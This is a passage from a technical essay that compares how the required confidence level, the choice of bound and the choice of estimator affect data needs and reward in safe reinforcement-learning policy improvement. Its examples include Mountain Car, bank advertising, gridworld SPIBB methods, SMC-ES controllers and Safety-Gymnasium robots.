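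This is encouraging for BCa, but the test was mild. A value from that gamma distribution has about a 1 in 23 million chance of exceeding ten times its average, whereas about one weight in 93 exceeds ten times the average in the ten-step example.

The paper calls an algorithm "safe" if it uses the concentration inequality and "semi-safe" if it uses either of the other two methods, because both can have error rates above δ. It defends these two methods by noting that doctors rely on BCa for medical research, and that in a changing environment, assuming a bell curve may be a minor error compared with assuming that nothing changes. The second argument makes sense as advice about where to spend effort, but it is a little odd as a defense, since two false assumptions are worse than one. The 2020 review by Theocharous and colleagues still presents all three methods as viable choices for checking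 a recommendation system before deployment.

### Mountain Car at 95 percent

In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. Thomas and colleagues set the floor at the initial policy's estimated return, so a certificate meant that the new policy was no worse than the one already running. They used δ = 0.05 in every experiment.

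They first gave their algorithm a fixed batch of 50, 200, 900 or 5,000 episodes and averaged the results over 100 trials. With 50 episodes, the concentration inequality never led to a new policy. The formula makes this unsurprising. Only 40 of the 50 episodes go into the test, and even at c = 1, the lowest threshold that the algorithm considers, the second margin term is 0.22. With 900 episodes the algorithm did find improvements, and with 5,000 it reached an optimal policy under all three bounds. The t-test needed less data than the concentration inequality, and BCa needed the least. (There was no batch size between 200 and 900, so 900 is where the improvement showed up and the real threshold may be lower.)

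A change to the candidate search brought the figure for the concentration inequality down to 400. To curb overfitting, the researchers restricted the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one:

π_mixed(a|s) = α · π_new(a|s) + (1 − α) · π_initial(a|s)

The value of α was chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the training data and checks how well the candidate does on the hidden part. If α is 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixture must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. This also helps with the heavy tail, since that action can now multiply the weight by at most 1.75. However, a policy constrained to stay close to the initial policy can't be as good as the best unconstrained one.

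The second set of experiments used an incremental version called Daedalus, which deploys each policy that passes, collects more episodes with it and tries again. The researchers ran a variant that keeps its old test data from round to round, and on Mountain Car they gave it 50 episodes per round. With BCa, the incremental algorithm could certify improvements from as few as 50 episodes. It also did better than the batch algorithm with equal data. With 200 episodes and either the t-test or BCa, the batch algorithm reached a return of about 0.6, while the incremental one reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Better policies visit better situations, so their data gives tighter bounds on even better policies. A test that fails early therefore loses more than one round of reward, because the company keeps collecting data with the old policy.

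The choice of bound appears to affect the data requirement more than the choice of confidence level. Both margin terms in the concentration inequality stay the same if m grows in proportion to ln(2/δ), so going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence would take 2.06 times the data, or about 1,850 episodes instead of 900. Switching from the concentration inequality to BCa lowered the requirement from 900 or 400 episodes to 50, a factor of between 8 and 18. This comparison favors BCa, because the 50 comes from the incremental algorithm and the other two figures from the batch one, but the gap is wide. If the BCa margin grows about as fast as a normal-distribution margin, 99.9 percent confidence would take 3.5 times the data, or roughly 175 episodes, which is still fewer than the concentration inequality needed at 95 percent.

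Bootstrap bounds become less reliable as the required confidence level rises. With 2,000 resampled averages, a 95 percent bound sits near the hundredth lowest, but a 99.9 percent bound sits near the second lowest, so it depends largely on two or three random draws. Drawing more resamples fixes that problem but doesn't make up for limited data. With 40 test episodes, a 99.9 percent bound depends on the far tail of a distribution that the tester has barely sampled. The good results for BCa at 95 percent are therefore weak evidence that it would be as reliable as stated at 99.9 percent.

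On Mountain Car, the algorithms wrongly certified a policy less than 0.6 percent of the time, for every bound and both search methods, against the allowed 5 percent. They made no errors on a small grid problem or on an advertising problem built from a large company's data. These low rates may partly reflect which policies were tested, since an error can only occur when the search proposes an unsafe one. If the search mostly proposes good policies, even a poor test will have a low error rate. The results therefore don't establish that a nominal 95 percent confidence level really delivered 99.4 percent or better, or that a higher level would have sacrificed reward needlessly.

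Repeated testing gives a better reason for a higher level. Each round of Daedalus can go wrong with probability δ, and the 2015 paper stated that the chance of at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most 2δ. This was a mistake. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects it to kδ and adds that the true figure may be lower. Mountain Car runs of 900 episodes, at 50 per round, have 18 rounds. At 95 percent confidence per round, the guarantee for the whole run is only that the chance of a bad policy is at most 90 percent. At 99.9 percent per round it is at most 1.8 percent. To get 95 percent confidence for the whole run, each round needs δ = 0.0028, which takes about 1.8 times the data per test with the concentration inequality. (These figures apply to the version that discards its test data after each new policy. The variant in the experiments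 reuses data that influenced later candidates, and the researchers don't claim a strict guarantee for it after its first change of policy.)

### Jiang and Li: varying the margin directly

All of these results are for one confidence level. Jiang and Li did vary the strictness of the test on Mountain Car, though they didn't express it as a probability. They scored each candidate by

estimate − C × standard error

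and kept the old policy if no candidate's score beat the old policy's value. If the estimate follows a bell curve, each C corresponds to a confidence level:

| C | Approximate confidence for one candidate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 1.64 | 95% |
| 2 | 97.7% |
| 2.33 | 99% |
| 3.09 | 99.9% |

The old policy chose among three actions at random. The researchers divided the data between training and testing in four different ways, learned a policy from each training part, and mixed it with the old policy in ten different proportions. They scored all 40 mixtures and recommended the one with the highest score. They compared ordinary importance sampling with their own "doubly robust" estimator, which first fits a model to predict returns and then uses importance sampling only to correct the model's mistakes. At each step it computes

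V̂(s) + ρ · ( r + γ · (estimate for the remaining steps) − Q̂(s, a) )

where V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions for the situation and for the action taken, r is the reward, ρ is the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, and γ discounts later rewards. If the model is good, the bracket is close to zero and a large ρ does little damage. If the model is bad, the estimate is noisy but still unbiased, provided that the model comes from separate data.

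With both estimators, reward was highest at C = 0, which means no safety margin. Most of the learned policies were good, so a margin only delayed their use. At a given C, the doubly robust estimator produced much larger gains than importance sampling, which could not accept policies that were very different from the old one.

An experiment with good candidates can only show how much return caution loses. Jiang and Li therefore ran a second experiment in which they trained the policies to minimize return, so every recommendation other than the old policy was a bad one. Here a smaller C made both methods less safe. With 5,000 episodes and the same C, the doubly robust estimator was at least as safe as importance sampling. The best C for a real deployment lies between these two cases and depends on how often training produces a bad policy, which neither experiment measures.

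The confidence levels in the table also overstate the protection. They hold for one candidate chosen in advance, but the procedure picks the highest-scoring of 40. Under the union bound, a 95 percent guarantee for the selected candidate would require C = 3.0 instead of 1.64, and a 99.9 percent guarantee would require about 4.1. The candidates are similar, so the C needed for each guarantee is probably lower than these values, but 1.64 is still too low for 95 percent.

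Better estimators can reduce variance only so far. Jiang and Li prove a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator when the tester assumes almost nothing about the environment, and their own method reaches it if its model is perfect. The bound comes from randomness in the environment, multiplied by the squared importance weights. Jiang and Li point out that the variance is zero if the model is perfect and the environment is not random. The car's motion in Mountain Car is not random, which favors their method, so I expect smaller gains on customers or patients.

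Later work also suggests that the choice of estimator can affect the safety margin more than the confidence level does. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill extend the doubly robust method and report mean squared errors that are often orders of magnitude lower than with existing methods. If a hundredfold reduction came entirely from lower variance, a margin based on the standard error would be ten times narrower. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent widens such a margin less than twofold.

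Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, found that the choice of estimator could determine whether a policy ever passed the safety test. They also used Mountain Car with 95 percent bootstrap bounds, but their new policies were learned independently of the old one and could drift far from it. Each of up to ten rounds supplied 300 episodes, 20 for training and the rest for testing. Two of the three learning methods produced policies that were better than the old one. Weighted importance sampling, which has lower variance than ordinary importance sampling but some bias, never detected the improvement. A purely model-based estimator and a weighted doubly robust one did detect it, in one case by the fourth round.

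A model can be wrong in a way that the bootstrap doesn't capture, because every resample reproduces the same mistake. Jiang and Li object to purely model-based estimates on the grounds that this bias is hard to measure from the data, so nobody knows how much to add to the margin. A tester who switches to such an estimator recovers a lot of reward but takes on a risk that δ doesn't cover, whether the required confidence level is 95 or 99.9 percent.

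### Risk plots from two banks

In *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh applied the three bounds to advertising on the websites of two banks. They present the results in what they call a risk plot, which shows the return that can be guaranteed from the data for a new policy at each confidence level. A manager can pick a level and read off the guaranteed clicks per visitor, or start from the current system's return and read off the confidence that the new policy will match it.

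The first bank's data covered a month, with seven offers and about 200,000 interactions. The second bank's data covered twelve offers and 4 million interactions. Most visitors saw offers chosen by a targeting system, and the researchers trained their policies on data from these visitors. A smaller group saw random offers, and the researchers used that group's data for validation and testing. It included about 20,000 interactions at the first bank and 250,000 at the second.

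On the second bank's data, the bounds ranked the same as on Mountain Car. The t-test guaranteed a higher return than the concentration inequality, and BCa gave higher confidence than the t-test for the same return. The plot comparing them covers only confidence levels from 50 to 90 percent. Under the t-test with this much data, the guaranteed return equals the estimate at 50 percent confidence, and it is 1.28 standard errors lower at 90 percent and 3.09 lower at 99.9 percent. Going from 90 to 99.9 percent therefore lowers the guarantee more than going from 50 to 90 percent.

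A lower guarantee reduces the bank's reward only if it falls below the floor. This is easy to check on a risk plot, because a policy whose whole curve is above the floor can be certified at the highest confidence level shown with no extra loss of reward.

The guarantee holds only if the confidence level is chosen before looking at the plots. Suppose a manager sees that the new policy clears the floor at 97 percent and reports 97 percent confidence, but would have deployed it at 80 percent. That manager's decisions can be wrong up to 20 percent of the time, because the lowest level the manager would accept determines which policies are deployed.

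The choice of performance measure matters as well as the confidence level. The researchers compared a policy trained to get a click on the current visit with one trained to maximize clicks over all of a visitor's visits. The first had better guarantees for clicks per visit, and the second for clicks per visitor. A bank that certifies a policy on clicks per visit at 99.9 percent confidence may still choose the worse policy for its business.

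The researchers also gave up some reward to make their policies easier to certify. Each policy showed its preferred offer with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picked one of the others at random, with ε = 0.1 in most experiments. At the second bank, the random strategy showed each of the twelve offers one time in twelve, so a visit on which the visitor saw the preferred offer has a weight of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Three such visits in a row have a weight of about 1,260. With ε = 0.5, these weights drop to 6 and 216 and the margin shrinks, but half of all visitors see an offer other than the preferred one. A higher confidence level multiplies the margin, so it favors a larger ε. The bank keeps losing the reward given up to random offers after the policy has passed, because the random choices are part of the policy.

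## Guarantees that cover every state or every candidate controller

On Mountain Car and at the two banks, each certificate covered a single quantity, the average return of one candidate policy. Other methods cover far more at once, such as the estimated effect of every action in every situation, or every controller that a search proposes. The union bound splits the allowed error δ among all these claims. With m claims, the ln(1/δ) in the earlier formulas becomes

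ln(m/δ) = ln m + ln(1/δ)

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent adds 3.9 to this sum, whatever m is. For one claim, the sum more than doubles, from 3.0 to 6.9. For a million claims, it rises by only 23 percent, from 16.8 to 20.7. With that many claims, higher confidence adds little to the lost reward, but the loss may already be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

### Changing the policy only where data is plentiful

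Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, try to improve an existing policy using only a fixed set of recorded episodes. They count how often each action occurs in each state, where a state is one situation that the policy can face. If a pair of state and action occurs fewer than N times, the new policy has to choose that action exactly as often as the old one did. The remaining probability in that state goes to whichever well-observed action looks best. (Their "bootstrapping" means falling back on the old policy, or baseline. It has nothing to do with the bootstrap bounds used on Mountain Car.)

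The paper illustrates the rule with a state that has four actions, two of them rare in the data:

| Action | Estimated value | Seen often enough? | Old policy | New policy | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the estimates are right, the old policy earns 2.6 on average in this state, the new one earns 3.0, and always choosing D would earn 4. The new policy can't choose D more often because D's high estimate is based on too little data. The relaxed rule lets the policy choose a rare action less often than before, but never more often, and earns 3.2 here. It has no safety guarantee, although in most of the experiments it was safer and earned more reward than the strict rule.

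A larger N makes more actions count as rare. If C also fell below N, B would be the only well-observed action left and would keep its old probability of 0.4, so the policy in this state would not change. The policy can therefore improve in a state only if at least two actions there are well observed. The confidence level affects the reward only when it changes N enough to move some state-action pair across the threshold.

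### The count that the theory requires

The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the new policy's average return is at most ζ below the old policy's. Laroche and colleagues give the required count for the case in which every pair of state and action reaches it:

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ)

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, V is the largest possible return, and γ discounts later rewards, as before. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the theorem to show that the 8 becomes 32 if some pairs fall short and the new policy has to copy the old policy for them.

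The 2^S appears because the proof bounds the error for every possible set of next states, to ensure that the estimated next-state probabilities are close to the true ones for every pair. With 25 states there are about 34 million sets. Multiplying by the 100 pairs and a further factor of 2 gives 6.7 billion claims, so at 95 percent confidence each claim is allowed to fail with a probability of about 7 in a trillion. The logarithm is 25.6 at 95 percent, 27.2 at 99 percent and 29.5 at 99.9 percent. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent therefore takes 15 percent more data.

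The main experiment used a world of this size, a five-by-five grid with four directions of movement. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves in the chosen direction 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips in one of the other three. With a discount factor of 0.95, the old policy earns 0.4 and the best possible policy earns 0.6. Suppose the user accepts a shortfall of ζ = 0.2, as large as the whole available improvement. V is 1 because no return can exceed 1. The version of the formula with 32 then requires 8.2 million visits to each pair at 95 percent confidence and 9.5 million at 99.9 percent.

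The largest data set in this experiment had 10,000 episodes. A return of 0.4 corresponds to roughly 18 steps per episode, so the data set held about 180,000 steps. Even if every step had visited the same state-action pair, the count would have been 45 times smaller than the theoretical N. Setting δ to 1, which means no confidence at all, lowers N only to 7.2 million visits. With the theoretical N, the new policy is therefore identical to the old one and earns 0.4 at any confidence level.

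The confidence level has no effect on reward here because the guarantee already leaves no reward to lose. The 15 percent increase is still large in absolute terms, at 1.25 million extra visits to every pair.

### Rewards at the counts used in practice

Laroche and colleagues treated N as a setting to tune and tried values from about 5 to 100. They generated 100,000 random data sets of each size and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1 percent. With N = 20, even the worst runs did not fall below the old policy's 0.4, and on large data sets the new policy came close to the optimum of 0.6. The results were slightly unsafe only for the lowest values of N with data sets of ten episodes. Learning without the constraint also improved on the old policy on average, but it fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even with large data sets. The old policy took some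 actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them, and a lucky example could make a bad action look excellent.

The theorem guarantees almost nothing about these results. Returns run from 0 to 1, but for N = 20 the theorem's error term is 128 at 95 percent confidence and 137 at 99.9 percent. The bound also includes the policy's predicted improvement, which is too small to offset that error. Laroche and colleagues call their starting bound "trivial" in all their experiments, and by this arithmetic their own bound is also trivial at the counts they used. The evidence that N = 20 is safe comes from the simulations. It is good evidence for this grid, but a hospital or a bank cannot rerun its history 100,000 times to find a suitable N.

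The right N also depends on the data. When the episodes came from a policy that moved at random, the method was not completely safe with N of 10 or less and 20 or fewer episodes. The paper's neural-network version, which steers a simulated helicopter, improved the average return with N as low as 1, but improved the worst tenth of runs only when N was at least 8.

The reward lost to the constraint also depends on the old policy. In randomly generated environments with a poor old policy, unconstrained learning earned more than the constrained version on small data sets and was also safe, because almost any change was an improvement. When the old policy was nearly optimal, only the constrained methods were safe.

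### A "high-confidence" competitor at 10 percent confidence

For comparison, Laroche and colleagues ran the 2015 method of splitting, searching and testing. Their version mixed a newly learned policy with the old one in eleven proportions and picked the mixture with the highest lower bound. They computed the bound with the t-test because they found the concentration inequality too conservative and the bootstrap too slow.

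They searched values of δ from 0.1 to 1 for the best results. Average return was highest at δ = 1, but that setting was strongly unsafe on small data sets. They judged δ = 0.9 the best compromise and used it in the main comparison, noting that it gives only 10 percent confidence and that δ = 1 gives none. At δ = 0.9 the method was nearly safe. It did slightly better than unconstrained learning on the larger data sets but still fell short of the optimum.

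When δ is above 0.5, the t-test's multiplier is negative, so the "lower bound" lies above the estimate, by 1.28 standard errors at δ = 0.9. The procedure is then biased toward mixtures whose value is uncertain. In the notation of Jiang and Li's experiment, δ = 0.9 corresponds to C = −1.28, which is even less cautious than the C = 0 that earned the most reward when most candidates were good.

Tuning δ this way gives the competing method its best chance at high reward, which is fair if the comparison is about reward. But the strictest confidence level tried was 90 percent, so the comparison can't show how much reward that method gets at 95 or 99.9 percent. Neither method had a useful guarantee at the settings compared.

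Robust MDP, another competitor, plans for the worst environment consistent with the data. The same 2^S makes the logarithm in its allowance for error so large that the allowance is only 6 percent wider at 95 percent confidence than at zero confidence. This explains why Laroche and colleagues saw little difference when they tried ten values of δ from 0.05 to 1. At every setting, the method kept the old policy unless it had at least 50,000 episodes. When the researchers removed the safety test, the method learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data was plentiful and the reward was reliably zero.

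A related method subtracts a penalty from the reward of each rarely tried action. With the theoretical constants and 90 percent confidence (δ = 0.1), the penalty is about 100 divided by the square root of the number of times the action has been tried. The only penalty that worked well on the grid used 0.003 in place of 100, so the theoretical penalty was about 30,000 times too large. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent would have increased it by another 9 percent.

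### Tighter counts make the confidence level matter more

Wienhöft and colleagues remove the 2^S from the logarithm by treating an action with many possible outcomes as an equivalent chain of yes-or-no steps. The agent either lands in the first state or moves to the next step, where it either lands in the second state or moves on again, and so on. Because each step has only two outcomes, the proof needs far fewer claims. The chain adds imaginary intermediate states, for at most S²A states in total, but these exist only in the proof, so the learning algorithm and the data don't have to change. The logarithm becomes ln(8S²A²/δ), so the required count grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it.

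With 1,000 states and four actions, the original logarithm goes from 705 to 709 when the confidence rises from 95 to 99.9 percent, an increase of 0.6 percent. The new one goes from 21.7 to 25.6, an increase of 18 percent. The tester pays far less at either level, but more of what remains depends on the confidence level. Wienhöft and colleagues also derive a second bound, which uses the beta distribution, as the Clopper–Pearson bound does. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, call it the best known for this problem. (Their restatement of the yes-or-no count has ζ in the denominator where it should have ζ².)

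*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of claims in another way. Its policy changes an action only if the new state-action pair has at least N visits and the action's recorded returns are at least as good as the average for that state. Otherwise it follows the old policy. The guarantee therefore concerns average returns instead of the probabilities of every next state, and the logarithm is ln(C/δ), where C is the number of pairs with at least N visits.

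Here are the required visits per pair on the five-by-five grid, again with ζ = 0.2. The last row assumes that all 100 pairs get the required visits.

| Bound | 95% | 99.9% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues | 8.2 million | 9.5 million | 15% |
| Wienhöft and colleagues, yes-or-no steps | 4.6 million | 5.8 million | 27% |
| Wienhöft and colleagues, beta distribution | 3.3 million | 4.5 million | 36% |
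| Sharma and colleagues | 76,000 | 115,000 | 51% |

Each bound in the table needs less data at 99.9 percent confidence than the bound in the row above needs at 95 percent. Switching to the better bound therefore saves more data than lowering the confidence level from 99.9 to 95 percent. The trend continues in *Deep SPI* (2025), which covers policies that learn a model of their environment. One of its sample requirements contains ln(2/δ), with no count of states inside the logarithm, so going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence roughly doubles the requirement.

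The grid experiment could not supply even 76,000 visits per pair, and researchers usually set N by hand. With N = 50, Sharma and colleagues applied their method to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The resulting policy deferred to the doctors more than 95 percent of the time, and a physician could quickly review its few recommendations. It was still the only policy tested whose estimated return exceeded that of the doctors' decisions. The returns were estimated from past records, so they don't show that patients would have done better.

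Engelen and colleagues keep the required count but use the data more efficiently. If the floor is equally slippery on every square, the slips on all the squares are evidence about one probability, so the tester can pool them. They also discard actions that the best policy could never use. In their experiments, these techniques reduced the data needed for the same guarantee by several orders of magnitude. On the five-by-five grid, pooling all 100 pairs would at best give each pair 180,000 visits from 180,000 steps. That would meet Sharma and colleagues' count at 99.9 percent confidence, if their proof could accommodate pooling, but the beta bound at 95 percent requires about 18 times as many visits.

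### Certifying a controller together with its reward

All these methods have to work with a fixed set of records. A designer with a simulator can generate as many test episodes as the computing budget allows, which changes what a higher confidence level costs. The algorithm in *SMC-ES* produces a neural-network controller for a simulated robot and declares a minimum reward for it. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of scenarios lead to a safety violation or to a reward below the declared minimum. A scenario is one starting position together with all the disturbances that follow. The algorithm works as follows:

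1. Draw a small, varied set of scenarios.
2. Search for a controller that violates no safety rule in any of them and whose lowest reward across the set is as high as possible. The search tries random changes to the network's parameters in opposite pairs and moves in the direction that does better, concentrating on the scenarios that currently go worst.
3. Declare a minimum reward slightly below the lowest one found, and test the controller on fresh random scenarios.
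4. If any of them breaks a safety rule or falls short of the declared reward, add those scenarios to the set and return to step 2. If none does, return the controller and its declared reward.

If the computing budget runs out first, the algorithm returns no solution. A failed test is less wasteful here than in the procedures described so far, because the scenarios that caused the failure help train the next candidate.

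The experiments all used ε = δ = 1 percent, and each certified controller passed well over 1,000 scenarios in a row. By the failure-free formula, a single test at these values needs only 459 scenarios, and 688 would be enough for 99.9 percent confidence. The extra scenarios help because the algorithm may test many controllers before one passes, and each test is another chance for a controller to pass by luck. The paper's proof applies the guarantee for one test to whichever controller passes first, without discussing these extra chances. A controller that fails in exactly 1 percent of scenarios has about a 0.004 percent chance of passing 1,000 in a row. By the union bound, tests of that length would keep the overall error probability below 1 percent for up to about 230 candidates.

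If the designer plans for 100 candidates, each test needs 757 scenarios for an overall confidence of 95 percent and 1,146 for 99.9 percent, an increase of 51 percent, compared with 130 percent for a single candidate. The extra scenarios account for a small part of the total computing time. For Humanoid, a simulated walking figure with many joints, the search took 16.6 hours on as many as 1,000 processor cores, or nearly 11,000 hours on one core. Even at ten seconds per scenario, the 389 extra scenarios would add about an hour of single-core time to each test.

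The certified rewards were competitive with the best averages that other researchers had reported for controllers without certificates:

| Task | Certified minimum | Certified minimum with noise | Best uncertified average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 | 11,888 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 5,766 | 10,133 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 4,722 | 7,397 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,272 | 4,104 |

The table doesn't show how much of the large gap on Ant is due to certification, because the learning algorithms are different and a minimum that holds in 99 percent of scenarios is naturally lower than an average. On another set of tasks, which imposed a speed limit, the certified controllers had no violations. Two of the uncertified controllers also had none, one on Humanoid and one on a running robot called HalfCheetah. Their average rewards were 5 and 2 percent higher than the certified minimums.

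The second column of the table shows the results with 1 percent random noise added to the robot's sensors and motors. At the same confidence level, the certified minimum fell by 10 to 27 percent. Some of that drop is reward lost to the constraint, since a noisy robot is harder to control.

A higher confidence level can also lower the declared reward without changing what the controller earns. Suppose a controller's rewards follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the designer declares the lowest reward seen in a failure-free test for ε = 1 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the test has 299 scenarios and the declared reward is typically about 72. At 99.9 percent, it has 688 scenarios and the declared reward is about 69. The controller still earns 100 on average, so the designer loses real reward only if a customer rejects it for falling below a required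 declared minimum, such as 70.

### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation is an older way to get the same kind of guarantee without a separate test. The designer draws N random scenarios and finds the best solution that satisfies the constraints in all of them. For convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, a standard sufficient sample size is

N ≥ (2/ε) · ( ln(1/δ) + d )

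where d is the number of decision variables, the quantities that the designer can adjust. The confidence level and the number of variables now share a sum. With ε = 1 percent, the formula gives:

| Decision variables | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | Increase from 95 to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,122 | 1,582 | 98% |
| 10 | 2,600 | 2,922 | 3,382 | 30% |
| 100 | 20,600 | 20,922 | 21,382 | 4% |
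| 1,000 | 200,600 | 200,922 | 201,382 | 0.4% |

In every row, the highest confidence level requires 782 more scenarios than the lowest. Each additional scenario adds a constraint, which can lower but never raise the best reward the designer can guarantee. However, 782 more among 200,000 will rarely make a noticeable difference.

The formula includes d because the same scenarios are used for both the search and the certificate. In a convex problem, at most d scenarios determine the best solution, and removing any other scenario would not change it. The exact guarantee is the Clopper–Pearson test with d − 1 failures allowed. With one variable, this reduces to the failure-free formula and requires only 299 scenarios at 95 percent confidence, so the simpler formula above is quite loose for small problems.

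Optimizing a neural-network controller is not a convex problem, so this guarantee does not apply. If it did, a network with 10,000 parameters would need about two million scenarios for ε = 1 percent at any of the three confidence levels. *SMC-ES* tests each candidate on fresh scenarios, so the number of parameters does not affect how many scenarios are needed. The number per candidate grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, so 100 candidates require 1,146 scenarios each at 99.9 percent confidence.

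## Simulated robots tested against a five percent failure limit

Simulated test episodes are easy to generate, so a shortage of data should rarely decide whether a policy passes. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each policy under each test condition. On one of their three tasks, this was too few to certify the only policy that came close to the safety limit, so they rejected it. The same data would have certified it at a slightly lower confidence level.

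The robots come from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated environments. In SafetyPointGoal, a small robot that can turn and move forwards or backwards must reach a goal on a floor with eight hazard zones, and entering a zone incurs a cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) explains that SafetyCar sets the same task for a robot with two independently driven wheels, which must work together for it to steer or move. In SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot earns reward by moving fast but incurs costs for breaking a speed limit.

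On each task, GS and colleagues trained one policy with each of four algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that maximize reward and ignore cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian subtract a penalty for cost and adjust the penalty's weight during training to try to hold the average cost to 25 per episode.

In the tests, an episode counted as a failure if its total cost exceeded 100 or if the robot did not complete its task (on SafetyPointGoal, reaching the goal). The limit on the failure rate was 5 percent, which the researchers also call "95% reliability", and the confidence level was 90 percent.

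Without any added noise, the policies failed at these rates:

| Training algorithm | SafetyAnt | SafetyCar | SafetyPointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.1% | 19.5% | 10.6% |
| TRPO | 99.9% | 19.7% | 12.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 80.9% | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 4.6% | 2.9% |

Nine of the twelve policies have failure rates so far above 5 percent that they would not pass at any sensible confidence level, and two have rates low enough to pass easily. The result for TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyCar depends on the confidence level.

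### A policy that passes at 95 percent and fails at 99

The TRPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyCar earned an average reward of 23.35 and failed in 460 of its 10,000 episodes. GS and colleagues rejected the policy because the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10 percent, just above the 5 percent limit. They had divided their 10 percent allowed error among nine noise settings, so they tested each one at 98.9 percent confidence.

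The table shows what would have happened if this had been the only test. The last two columns assume a true failure rate of 4.67 percent and a fallback that earns no reward, such as leaving the car parked.

| Confidence in this test | Failures allowed | Bound for 460 failures | Result | Pass probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 471 | 0.0488 | pass | 59% | 13.8 |
| 95% | 463 | 0.0496 | pass | 44% | 10.3 |
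| 98.9% (90% shared over nine) | 450 | 0.0510 | fail | 22% | 5.2 |
| 99% | 449 | 0.0511 | fail | 21% | 4.9 |
| 99.9% | 433 | 0.0528 | fail | 6% | 1.3 |

The car policy that earns a reward of 23.35 can be certified only up to about 96.6 percent confidence. At higher levels the operator has no certified policy, because the other three fail almost three to four times as often as the limit allows. The bound on the car's failure rate rises only from 0.0488 to 0.0528 across the whole table.

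The 4.67 percent comes from testing the same policy three times. It failed 460 times in the first test, then 481 and 459 times when GS and colleagues reran the unmodified SafetyCar task as the baseline for two other experiments. Judged on a single test at 95 percent confidence, the policy would have passed with 459 or 460 failures but not with 481. Chance alone makes such a count vary by about 21 failures (one standard deviation), while raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent lowers the number allowed by only 14.

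Together, the three runs contain 1,400 failures in 30,000 episodes. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.0496 at 99 percent confidence and 0.0506 at 99.9 percent, so tripling the data would certify the policy at 99 percent but not at 99.9. The policy probably meets the five percent limit, so rejecting it loses reward to certification.

### Episodes needed close to the limit

The table below lists all of GS and colleagues' test lengths for a 5 percent limit at 90 percent confidence, next to approximate figures for 99.9 percent confidence.

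| Failures seen | Episodes, 90% | Observed failure rate | Episodes, 99.9% | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% | 135 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% | 181 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% | 220 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% | 257 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% | 324 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% | 476 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% | 750 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% | 1,510 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% | 2,680 | 3.7% |

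The SafetyCar policy, with an observed rate of 4.6 percent, lies beyond the bottom of the table. If that rate held exactly, a single test would need roughly 5,100 episodes at 90 percent confidence, 8,200 at 95, 16,000 at 99 and 28,000 at 99.9. (The Wald interval gives 7,400 episodes at 95 percent and 26,000 at 99.9. Both are slightly too few.)

At those sizes, a policy with a true failure rate of 4.6 percent passes about half the time. Giving it a 90 percent chance of passing takes about 25,000 episodes at 95 percent confidence and 55,000 at 99.9 percent. The extra episodes might add a few hours of computing in a simulator but could be prohibitive on a physical robot.

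### Adding a delay to the car's controls

Two remedies are to run more episodes or to use a slightly more cautious policy. The researchers' results include an example of such a policy, from tests of how the car copes when its actions take effect one, two or five time steps late. With a delay of two steps and no added noise, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 4.14 percent of episodes instead of 4.60, and its average reward fell from 23.35 to 21.90.

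The upper bound for the delayed car was 0.0464, so it passed. With 414 failures, it would have passed even if the researchers had required 99.9 percent confidence for all twelve settings in the delay experiment together. An operator who could add this delay deliberately would give up about 1.5 points of reward to reach 99.9 percent confidence, while one who could only accept or reject the original policy would lose all 23.35.

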